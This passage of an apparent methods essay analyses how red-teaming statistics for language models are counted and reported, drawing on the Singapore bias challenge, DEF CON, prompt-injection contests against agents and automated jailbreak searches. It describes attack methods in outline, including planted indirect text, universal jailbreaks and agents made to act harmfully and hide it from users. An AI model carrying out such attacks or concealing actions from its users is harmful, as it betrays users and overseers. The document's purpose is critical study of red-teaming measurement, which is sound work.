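| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
| Race, religion, ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
| Geography, national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
| Socio-economic | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
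| Unique challenges | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

The order of the categories by success rate differs between the two sessions. "Race, religion and ethnicity" has the highest rate in English and the lowest in the regional languages, while the reverse is true of "unique challenges". The same chi-square test gives about 5.0 for English and 9.0 for the regional languages, both below the usual significance threshold of 9.5. The 77.3% may reflect something real, such as weak safeguards on caste or age bias in local languages, but it is based on only 119 submissions about different subjects.

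### Flagged responses are not attempts

Under the English results, IMDA writes that in the race, religion and ethnicity category "55.6% of all prompts led to an exploit". This wrongly describes the denominator. The 55.6% is 115 divided by 207, and the 207 are conversations that testers had flagged because they believed the model had shown bias. That total excludes conversations in which the tester saw nothing wrong, and a flagged conversation could contain several prompts. Elsewhere in the report, IMDA correctly defines the success rate as the fraction of flagged prompts that annotators also judged harmful.

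The difference could be large. If testers flagged half of their English conversations about race, religion and ethnicity, they held 414 such conversations, and the success rate per attempt was about 28%. In the contest on planted text described earlier, entrants submitted only a quarter of their attempts. The same ratio in Singapore would lower the overall success rate from 60% to 15%. IMDA hasn't published the number of attempts, so both the 28% and the 15% could be far from the true rates.

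A success rate per submission mostly measures how often the annotators agreed with the testers. A tester who flags only blatant cases will have a higher rate than one who flags anything doubtful, even if the models respond to both in the same way. So the nearly equal rates in the first table show that annotators accepted about three in five submissions in every category, not that the models were equally prone to each kind of bias. If testers flagged half of their gender conversations but only a quarter of those in the open category, the rates per attempt would be about 31% and 16%, and the models would be more prone to gender bias. If those flagging rates were reversed, the models would be more prone to bias in the open category.

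For the same reason, we can't treat the number of submissions as a measure of search effort. Gender may have the most submissions because testers tried it most often, or because those attempts succeeded more often. The finding shares fit both explanations, and we would need a log of all the conversations, flagged or not, to tell them apart.

### The regional languages

IMDA also reports that 69.4% of the findings came from the regional-language session and 30.6% from the English one. It takes this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English. The regional-language session produced more findings both because it had more submissions, 1,380 against 829, and because annotators accepted a larger share of them, 67.2% against 49.2%.

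The odds form from the previous section separates the effect of submission numbers from the effect of success rates. There were 1.66 regional submissions for every English one, and a regional submission was 1.36 times as likely to succeed. Multiplying these gives 2.27 regional findings for every English one, which corresponds to the published share of 69.4%. The regional languages would have had 62.5% of the findings if success rates had been equal, and about 58% if the numbers of submissions had been equal.

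So part of the signal remains. The 18-point gap in success rate is much larger than any difference between the combined category rates, and a chi-square test gives a statistic of about 70 on 1 degree of freedom. Clustering would have to increase the variance about 18 times for the gap to stop being statistically significant. The evidence is weaker if we count countries instead of submissions. IMDA says the models did worse than in English in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi, or in seven countries out of nine. Nine tosses of a fair coin give at least seven heads about 9% of the time.

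The 58% might be too low. Both sessions lasted two hours, so if testers flagged more in the second because the models showed more bias, evening out the submissions removes some of the effect we want to measure. But testers may also have flagged more because they had two hours' practice by then and IMDA's instructions allowed them to reuse prompts from the English session in their own language.

A bigger problem is that different people judged the two sessions. If the national annotators were more lenient in counting successes than IMDA's staff, or better at recognising a local stereotype, the regional success rate would be higher even if the models behaved identically. The two sessions' rates differ by a factor of 1.36, while the automated judges compared in the first section differed by a factor of four on the same replies. Human annotators with a shared guide probably differ less than those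 judges did, but IMDA acknowledges that red teamers and annotators had their own ideas of what counts as bias.

Testers' impressions also varied by country. According to Yap and Tsukiji, the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found harmful responses easier to obtain in English, while the other five found it easier in their own languages. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI*, a blog post published before the full report, also says English was easier for some countries. For Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, the success rates suggest the opposite. Stricter judging in the English session would explain the mismatch, since testers would remember all the responses they had flagged, including those IMDA later rejected. Having the same bilingual annotators judge a sample from both sessions would test this.

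### From the report to the headlines

IMDA calls its results "indicative signals" and lists four things that could confound a comparison: how widespread a bias is in a culture, whether the model has learned it, whether the safeguards catch it, and whether the prompts were good enough to bring it out. It adds that testers used different prompts on different models, that a few experts can't represent a whole country, and that the testers' language skills influenced the regional share.

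These warnings omit two facts that directly affect the shares. The categories had different numbers of submissions, and testers earned points for spreading their successes. IMDA also suggests that developers could use the category breakdown to pinpoint where to strengthen safeguards, which treats the shares as a guide to weakness. Its executive summary includes the finding shares and the 69.4%, but the success rates appear only in the body of the report.

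Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* calls gender bias "the most prevalent issue". The article correctly reports that gender accounted for 26.1% of successful exploits. But "prevalent" describes the models' behaviour, whereas the figure is a share of the exploits found.

The headline's claim is broader, because "bias incidents" could include bias encountered by any user, and most users in the region were not flagging responses for points in a two-hour session. The share of all such incidents that occur in regional languages depends on how many people use each language with these models, which the challenge didn't measure. The article also says that bias was significantly higher in regional languages and cites the 69.4% as support. That may well be true, but the relevant comparison is 67.2% against 49.2%.

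Campaign Asia also reports that 86.1% of incidents needed only one prompt, and presents this as evidence of how easily the models produce bias. This figure is also a share of findings. A success with one prompt earned three times as much as a success with three, and a longer conversation earned nothing, so testers had good reason to look for short conversations and leave out longer ones. The 1,150 or so single-prompt findings show that one prompt can be enough, but not how often that happens.

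Other coverage also used the wrong denominator. In the Straits Times article *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, Chia (2025) wrote that more than half of "the 5,313 answers generated by the four AI models" were biased. That number combines 2,209 submissions from Singapore with 3,104 from an online round in December. Annotators accepted 1,887 of the online submissions. The models generated many other answers that nobody flagged. In *AI literacy even more crucial now with inherent biases in AI*, Siew (2025) gave the finding as "half of the AI answers generated were biased". A reader could easily conclude that half of all chatbot answers are biased, but the study found that annotators agreed with three in five of the testers' complaints.

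### What changed in 2026

For the second edition, held in January 2026 and focused on data leaks, IMDA replaced finding shares with success rates. The *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types of technique and reports a success rate for each, calculated over all attempts, which avoids the main problem with the 2024 figures. Testers proved a success by submitting a secret string hidden in the application, so the result no longer depended on an annotator's opinion of what counts as harmful.

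The success rates were higher in the regional languages than in English for three of the four types, and lower for the fourth, at 26.26% against 37.56%. IMDA doesn't print the number of attempts beside any of these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the 11-point gap comes from thousands of attempts or a few dozen. The regional rates are also averages of the countries' rates. If one country succeeded in 1 of 2 attempts and another in 10 of 100, their average would be 30%, although only 11 of the 102 attempts worked. The 2024 report printed its counts, which made the recalculation above possible, even though its shares look less precise than these rates to two decimal places.

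## How the search decides which categories appear

Gender had the largest share of findings in the Singapore challenge because testers submitted the most conversations about it, but IMDA's figures don't show why testers favoured that category. Other organisers have published more about what their testers attacked, what those testers were paid and which results were left out of the count. Each of these factors can make jailbreaks in one category more likely to appear in the report than those in another.

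Software security has an older version of this problem. Databases of software flaws record what researchers disclose, and journalists and vendors use the counts to argue that one type of flaw is spreading or that one product is safer than another. Christey and Martin, who maintained two such databases, objected to this use of the counts in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) and blamed four kinds of bias. Selection bias comes from researchers' choices about which software to examine and which flaws to look for, and publication bias from how much of their work they disclose. Abstraction bias comes from how a database splits flaws into entries, since the same ten flaws may get one identifier or ten. Measurement bias comes from mistakes in verifying and rating flaws. Christey told eWeek that the most common error was to present statistics without accounting for the biases in the original data. Red-team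 findings have all four biases, and prizes and automated searches add to them.

### What testers choose to attack

At the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in a public contest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) calls the format "jeopardy-style", meaning players pick tasks from a board. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks and the number of conversations for each. Players held 2,350 conversations to get a hidden credit card number out of a model, and only 191 to show that a model overcorrects for bias against minorities.

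More tries make a discovery likelier. If one try exposes a flaw with probability p, and the tries are independent, then k tries expose it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A flaw that appears in one conversation in 1,000 would have a 17% chance of turning up at least once in 191 conversations and a 90% chance in 2,350. So when testers choose what to attack, the categories they prefer make up a larger share of the flaws found, even if the models are equally weak in every category.

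The popularity of a task at DEF CON didn't match how vulnerable models were to it. ITPro Today reports that 24% of submissions succeeded in getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another, compared with 45% for getting a model to give false information about the law. But players held 773 conversations on the first task and 435 on the second. If they submitted the same fraction of conversations on both, the ratio of successes would be 186 to 196. The two tasks would then make up nearly equal shares of the findings, although the second task's success rate is almost twice the first's.

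In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) expected testers who were free to choose what to attack to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. In their own exercise, 225 testers received randomly generated instructions that named the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. They sorted these dialogues by theme, together with dialogues from DEF CON, an earlier Anthropic exercise, and ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The table gives five of the 20 themes as a percentage of each set.

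| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Crime and malicious use | 15.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

The table counts conversations, whether or not they exposed a failure, and the models differed, so it shows where people put their effort rather than where the models were weak. But testers can't find many failures in categories they rarely test. A ranking of AI failures based on the Anthropic dialogues would put malicious requests near the top, while one based on the STAR dialogues would put gender and race bias there. Neither set looks much like what users flagged. Open-ended instructions didn't produce broader coverage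 either, since the Anthropic and DEF CON dialogues clustered in areas that their organisers had not singled out as main targets.

### How testers choose to attack it

Testers choose a method as well as a target, and the mix of methods can reverse the order of two categories. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, they could write to an AI agent directly or plant text in material that the agent would read, which is an indirect attack. The success rates per session were:

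| Harm category | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited actions | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objectives | none | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Whole contest | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

In the last column, confidentiality breaches lead prohibited actions by 17.1% to 15.9%. Yet indirect attacks produced prohibited actions more often than confidentiality breaches. If w is the fraction of a category's sessions that used indirect attacks, and the last column pools all its sessions, then

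combined rate = (1 − w) × direct rate + w × indirect rate

Solving for w gives (17.1 − 7.8) / (29.8 − 7.8) = 0.42 for confidentiality breaches and (15.9 − 4.2) / (36.8 − 4.2) = 0.36 for prohibited actions. Confidentiality had a larger portion of the more effective kind of attack. An equal mix of direct and indirect attacks in both categories changes the order:

- confidentiality breaches: (7.8 + 29.8) / 2 = 18.8%
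- prohibited actions: (4.2 + 36.8) / 2 = 20.5%

Prohibited actions lead whenever indirect attacks exceed about 34% of sessions in both categories. An even split isn't the correct mix either, since an agent that never reads outside material faces only direct attacks. For that agent, confidentiality breaches lead by 7.8% to 4.2%.

Conflicting objectives, where the agent adopts a harmful goal that overrides its safety guidelines, has the lowest combined rate because the table has no indirect attacks for it. Among direct attacks, it comes second.

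None of these rates matches the contest's headline totals, where 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of 3.4%, not 12.7%. The table's rates are per session, and one session can contain several attempts.

The later contest on planted text has a similar difficulty. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates per attempt of 4.82% for agents that use tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. Given the number of attempts, the gaps are too large to be luck, but they reflect more than how vulnerable each setting is. Three of the 13 models can't process images, so they were left out of the computer-use scenarios. In those scenarios, the success rate was 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5, so the average depends heavily on which models people attacked. The coding scenarios used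 transcripts from real coding agents, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this made the scenarios harder to attack because they resembled the models' safety training.

Even with these rates, coding would produce as many findings as tool use if it received 1.9 times as many attempts.

### Does uneven effort matter if the ranking is stable?

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios, and they caution against reading the absolute success rates as measures of security in real use. They still think the ranking of the models is sound, with good reason. The ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates had no clear relation to the number of attackers. The platform also hid the models' names and made the default choice of model effectively random.

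This supports ranking models by success rate. It gives much weaker support for ranking harm categories, because participants could switch freely between scenarios and the paper describes no random default scenario.

The number of successful attacks is also a poor basis for ranking the models, because some models were attacked more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. At success rates of 8.5% and 0.5%, Gemini had roughly 1,670 successful attacks and Claude 60, a ratio of 28 to 1, while the ratio of the rates is 17 to 1. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its public summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, says the models differed sharply in "how many successful attacks were found", which is more misleading than comparing success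 rates.

Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues ran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks against the models, which removed the participants' choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, came third at 45%, behind Qwen3 VL at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. This suggests that Gemini's contest result partly reflected what people had tried on it, although the rerun isn't neutral, since most of its attacks had originally succeeded against the weaker models.

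### Prizes

The earlier Gray Swan contest used its $171,800 in prizes to reward the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a target. Rewarding every success sends testers to the easiest category and increases its share, while rewarding the first break sends them to unbroken targets and evens out the shares. The published results don't show which incentive was stronger. The coverage bonuses in Singapore worked like the first-break prize.

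Some prize rules exclude known weaknesses from the findings. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a second DEF CON contest, in which participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. They earned cash if a panel from the model's safety programme agreed that they had shown a need for further public disclosure. A harm that OLMo's documentation already covered would presumably have earned nothing, however often it occurred, so the findings from such a contest overrepresent undocumented harms.

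Weidinger and colleagues paid testers for their time, so testers had no financial reason to prefer one rule over another, though they would still have differed in skill.

### A few skilled people

In the planted-text contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the categories they were interested in or good at will dominate the findings. Even one person can visibly affect the findings. When Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, the largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant and spread over 21 scenarios and nine models.

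Vulnerability databases show the same effect. Christey and Martin describe how, in August 2008, a single researcher with a crude but effective method caused a large spike in reported symlink flaws, which involve files that point to other files. Reports rose because somebody had become good at finding these flaws, not because the flaws had become more common in software.

Testers also learn during a contest, so the order in which categories appear matters. The earlier Gray Swan contest introduced new behaviours each week. Its organisers note that OpenAI's o3 model joined late and that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. A harm category that opens in the last week could likewise have an inflated success rate, because testers arrive with attacks that already work elsewhere. But it has less time to accumulate findings, so its share of them could be too low even though its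 success rate is too high.

Expertise doesn't always make attacks more successful. Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group, who should know the stereotypes best. The members' success rate did not differ significantly from outsiders'.

### Category lists taken from earlier work

A jailbreak that no category covers has little chance of appearing in the report. Most research teams reuse a list of harms, as noted in the first section, and inherit its gaps. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks. The ten who worked with existing collections seldom questioned the definitions of harm that came with the data.

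When they did make changes, they followed their own sense of what mattered. One considered requests about illegal acts the most important and "most straightforward", and mostly chose those over requests for fake news about celebrities. Another deleted 100 copyright requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Copyright would then make up a smaller share of any findings based on the trimmed set, and every other category a larger share, even though the model hadn't changed.

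Repetition has the opposite effect and inflates a category's count. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, another popular collection, contains more than 100 harmful actions, but that most are rewordings of the same one. If a model fails on the original request, it will probably fail on many of the rewordings, and the category then gets dozens of findings from one weakness.

A team can also derive its categories from the attacks it collects. One interviewee grouped users' attempts to break a chatbot into six types of risk after collecting them, while another had fixed 22 categories in advance. Grouping afterwards can reveal unexpected harms, but the researcher then decides where each case belongs, so two researchers could publish different shares for the same conversations.

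### What an automated search rewards

The objective of an automated search determines which attacks it keeps. If the only goal is a high harmfulness score, the search may repeatedly return to one effective family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The categories in which that family works then account for most of the discovered jailbreaks.

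Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied it to language models with a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then holds the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

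After 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, about 92 of the 100 stored prompts worked. Each category has ten cells, so it can have at most ten findings. If every prompt works, each category's share is exactly 10% for any model. With 92 successes, no share can exceed 10/92, or 10.9%. The lowest possible share is 2/92, or 2.2%, which occurs only if all eight failures are in the same category.

In the invented model with 800 fraud jailbreaks and 200 weapons jailbreaks, a full grid with ten cells for each category would return ten jailbreaks of each kind. The detection probability would therefore be 10/800 = 1.25% for fraud and 10/200 = 5% for weapons. Each jailbreak in a larger category has a smaller chance of keeping a cell, which exactly cancels the difference in numbers, so the report would show an even split.

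Samvelyan and colleagues chose an even split because they wanted varied examples for diagnosing models and training them to be safer, so it makes sense to have ten examples in each category. Their program also chooses the cell before a model writes the prompt, partly because the model might otherwise leave out entire categories. The program sends more attempts to cells where its prompts have done badly, whereas a tester paid per success would favor cells where they had done well.

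*T-MAP* (2026) uses the same kind of grid to attack AI agents, with eight harm categories and eight styles, and picks the cell to work on uniformly at random. In the main experiment, which targeted GPT-5-mini, the search made 300 attempts in each of five environments, or about five per cell. On average, the agent fully carried out the harmful task in 57.8% of cells (37 of 64). Category shares can differ more here, since a category could have from zero to eight of the 37 successes. A low share would mean that about five attempts per cell had rarely worked in that category, but it wouldn't show how many other jailbreaks the category has.

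The experiment's results also depended heavily on the search method. With the same agent, grid and number of attempts, a search method modelled on Rainbow Teaming succeeded in 32.5% of cells. Simpler methods that did not use results from other cells did worse, and their successes tended to cluster in small regions of the grid, which a reader could easily mistake for the agent's weak spots.

A grid doesn't set the share of findings in each harm category unless harm category is one of its axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts attacks by strategy and encoding, which limits how many attacks it keeps for each strategy, but the harm shares still depend on the requests that the search starts from. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) does use harm categories, and it reports coverage, the percentage of cells that contain a prompt.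 Coverage is a more natural summary of a grid than shares of findings, because it doesn't look like a measure of how common each kind of jailbreak is.

### The decision to submit

In many contests, judges see only the attempts that testers submit. Participants in the planted-text contest made 271,588 attempts and submitted only a quarter of them, deciding after they saw the agent's response. Nobody judged the other 203,954. The published success rate of 3.2% counts all of these as failures, so the true rate per attempt is at least that high, apart from judges' mistakes.

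Overlooked successes change each category's share of the findings if testers overlook a larger fraction in some categories than in others, which seems likely. A player can see at once whether a hidden credit card number appears in the reply. To demonstrate overcorrection at DEF CON, a player had to compare a model's answers about a majority and a minority group and show that they were inconsistent. Players probably missed more successes on that task, which would lower overcorrection's share of the findings.

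The DEF CON results also show how easily the denominator of a success rate can be overlooked. Players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42% of submissions but 15% of conversations. (The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39% without explaining the difference.) ITPro Today wrote that the organisers had sifted through "2,702 submissions", but that is the number accepted. The success rates it lists by task, from 76% for faulty mathematics down to 20% for excusing human rights violations, are rates per submission. The 76% rate means that players could recognise a model's mathematical errors, and it may be a poor measure of how often models make them.

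### Judges' mistakes

A judge can reject a real success or accept a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the fraction of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the fraction of failures that it accepts. The measured success rate is then, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

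In their example, attacks on two models both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases for each model. But the judge is more likely to count an attack as successful for one model than for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same formula applies to two harm categories. If they had these measured rates and equal numbers of attempts, the first category would make up 60/106, or 57%, of the findings instead of half.

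Even a judge with the same error rates in every category distorts the shares. Suppose it accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures, and attacks truly succeed 10% of the time for fraud and 1% for weapons. The measured rates are

- fraud: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5%
- weapons: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.9%

A true ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 2.3 to 1, and about 85% of the accepted weapons cases aren't jailbreaks. False positives therefore inflate the categories where real success is rarest. They also mean that a category's share of findings is no longer proportional to its share of jailbreaks times its detection probability, since that proportionality depends on every finding being a jailbreak.

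A category can look weak largely because few of its test requests ask for anything clearly forbidden. This happened in a study by Chu and colleagues, later examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that used ten test requests for each of 16 forbidden uses. Political activities had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban on them. But only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless, so a model that answered all ten would get ten successes for between one and eight violations.

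Who judges the dialogues matters more in some categories than in others. Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group and outsiders rate dialogues. For hate speech, members considered the rule broken in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two categories had equal numbers of dialogues, hate speech would make up 53% of the violations found by members and 50% of those found by outsiders.

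Organisers may also define success more strictly in some scenarios than in others. Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide it from the user, but in 7 of their 41 scenarios they checked only the action. About 53% of the attacks that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to act also met the concealment requirement, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dropping that requirement would therefore roughly double the number of successful attacks on Gemini and quadruple the number on Opus. A harm category with many action-only scenarios would have more findings for this reason alone.

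### Duplicates, caps and secrecy

Removing duplicates lowers the share of categories in which one trick works many times. The size of the drop depends on what counts as a duplicate, an effect Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so one participant's 63 near-identical attacks were counted separately. If a team merged attacks built on the same template, those 63 would count as one, and the 21 scenarios in which the template worked would lose most of those entries.

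A cap has a similar effect, because it removes findings only from groups that exceed it. The planted-text benchmark kept at most nine attacks per model and behaviour, which left 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 for Claude Opus 4.5. This reduced the ratio between them from 28 to 1 among successful attacks to about 8 to 1.

A cap on the number of attacks per group hides differences in how many were found if nearly every group reaches it. The benchmark from the earlier Gray Swan contest includes up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, taken from those that passed a stricter judge. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum is 4,840 attacks, and the benchmark contains 4,700. A harm category's share of the benchmark therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the 44 behaviours the organisers assigned to it. The share for confidentiality breaches would have been nearly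 the same if testers had found ten times as many of them.

Organisers also withhold findings, usually for good reasons. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All 95 worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but none worked on the closed models. The companies received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. This keeps dangerous material away from attackers, but anyone who tallies the public attacks by category is studying attacks that worked only on weaker models.

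Commercial interests can have the same effect. Christey and Martin expected articles in 2013 about the changing number of flaws in industrial control systems. They noted that one prominent researcher, who had published many such flaws, now kept them private to give a new business a competitive advantage. The published count could fall even if the researcher kept finding as many flaws as before.

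## What the risk of a category refers to

The invented model in the second section had exactly 1,000 jailbreaks, 800 for fraud and 200 for weapons, so the shares were 80% and 20% by definition. For a real model, even someone who knew its response to every possible input couldn't say what fraction of its jailbreaks concern fraud until they had decided what to count.

### Three ways to change a share without changing the model

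Suppose a model has ten jailbreaks, five for fraud and five for weapons. If someone rewords one of the fraud jailbreaks a thousand times and every version works, fraud has 1,005 of the 1,010 jailbreaks, or 99.5%, although nobody has found a new weakness. The rewordings count even before anyone writes them, because the jailbreak share is supposed to cover jailbreaks that nobody has found. The full set contains every input that works, so a category's size depends heavily on how many ways its jailbreaks can be phrased.

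A possible remedy is to merge the rewordings, but that requires choosing one to represent the jailbreak, and their chances of success can differ greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the target model. The rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. One request had about a one in a million chance of success in its original wording and a 19% chance in its most successful rewording.

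Probabilities like these also make it harder to distinguish a jailbreak from a failed attempt. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on another. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that a measured success rate can drop sharply when the test for a jailbreak requires repeated success. A prompt that works half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of working ten times in a row.

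A lenient test has the opposite problem. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak technique applied, to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. If one harmful reply in 10,000 is enough to count as a jailbreak, most plainly worded harmful requests are jailbreaks of that model.

A report that counts the prompts that produced an unsafe reply can show more failures just because each prompt was sent more times, even if the model's rate of unsafe replies hardly changes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts to another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With five replies per prompt, 7.50% of the replies were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply. In a second run with 150 replies per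 prompt, 7.54% of the replies were unsafe, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled to 1,554.

The second difficulty is that one jailbreak may work in every category. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as an easily applied procedure that turns any question into an input the model will answer as if it had no restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks that work across a range of harm categories in every system it has tested (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

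Suppose a model has four jailbreaks that work only for fraud and two universal ones that work for fraud, weapons and malicious code. Fraud's share depends on how the testers count the universal jailbreaks, and none of the following three rules is wrong. If they file both under weapons, because they were trying to get weapons content when they found them, fraud has four of the six jailbreaks, or 67%. If they enter each one once under every category, fraud has six of ten entries, or 60%. If they give each category a third of each one, fraud has 4⅔ of six, or 78%.

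In practice, universality is a matter of degree. The research non-profit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, so an attack can be universal for hacking and not for biology. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for hacking would cost an attacker $24, and finding an attack that worked in every domain tested would cost $58. Difficulty can vary far more between categories. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

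The third difficulty is the category scheme. In the Singapore challenge, gender bias had the largest share of findings, at 26.1%. If IMDA had merged "race, religion and ethnicity" with "geography and national identity", which overlap a good deal, the combined category would have had 607 of the 1,335 findings, or 45.5%. Its success rate would have been 59.8%, between the two separate categories' rates of 60.4% and 59.2%. Merging categories adds their shares but averages their success rates, so an organiser can put almost any subject at the top of a table of shares by defining it broadly enough.

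The jailbreak share is therefore undefined until someone fixes the unit counted, the category scheme and the weight of each unit. The weights matter even once the unit and scheme are fixed, because averaging separate success rates can give a different result from pooling all the attempts, as it does with IMDA's regional rates for 2026. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, reports the two figures separately.

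### Counting techniques or requests instead

Counting techniques instead of wordings would reduce the thousand rewordings to one entry, and a developer who wants to know how many defences to repair needs roughly that number. But techniques can be combined, which makes them hard to count too. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, recombined them automatically and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks of the two weakest models. Whether to count these as hundreds of techniques or as a much smaller number of building blocks is again a choice. The problem of universal jailbreaks also remains, because a technique that works for several kinds of request has no harm category of its own.

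Counting forbidden requests works better. The tester lists things the model shouldn't do, assigns each to one category, and records which ones at least one attack can get the model to do. Rewording an attack then doesn't add to the count, and a universal jailbreak counts once for each request it unlocks. Much published research already does this. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attack success rate" is usually the fraction of goals achieved, such as getting help with a phishing website, rather than the fraction of attacks that work.

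The resulting shares are well defined, but they depend on the list and on the number of tries. For example, a list might have 100 fraud requests and 100 weapons requests, with each try succeeding 10% of the time for fraud and 0.1% of the time for weapons. After one try at each request, the expected successes are 10 for fraud and 0.1 for weapons, so fraud has 99% of the expected total. After 1,000 tries at each, practically all the fraud requests and about 63 of the weapons requests have succeeded, and fraud's share is 61%. After 10,000 tries at each, nearly every request has succeeded, and each category has about half.

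With enough tries, each category's share of the successes approaches its share of the request list, whatever the model. Angell and colleagues came close to that limit with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, which gave at least one harmful reply to 99.5% of their 313 requests after 10,000 samples. Category shares computed from those successes would reflect almost only how many requests the benchmark's designers wrote for each category.

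Counting requests deals with reworded attacks and universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't determine whose requests should be on the list or how hard anyone will try to get them answered.

### A threat model makes the target definite

Chouldechova and colleagues answer both questions with what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- success criteria, which determine for any request and reply whether the reply counts as forbidden behaviour;
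- a distribution of goals, which gives the probability that an attacker wants each forbidden thing;
- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and the methods they may use.

The success criteria are an ideal standard, such as an expert's verdict on whether a reply breaks the company's policy. A real judge approximates this standard, just as a list of test requests approximates the distribution of goals. Researchers also need to state how they combine several tries at one goal, so that the quantity they want to estimate is well defined even if their estimate is poor.

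Leaving out the last step can make a comparison invalid. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method sampled 392 replies to each request and selected only the most promising one, whereas the older method sampled one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. The two percentages measure different things, like a two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another.

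Llama 2 7B gave at least one reply that counted as a success for 83% of 160 forbidden requests when each was simply asked 50 times with the randomness turned up. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

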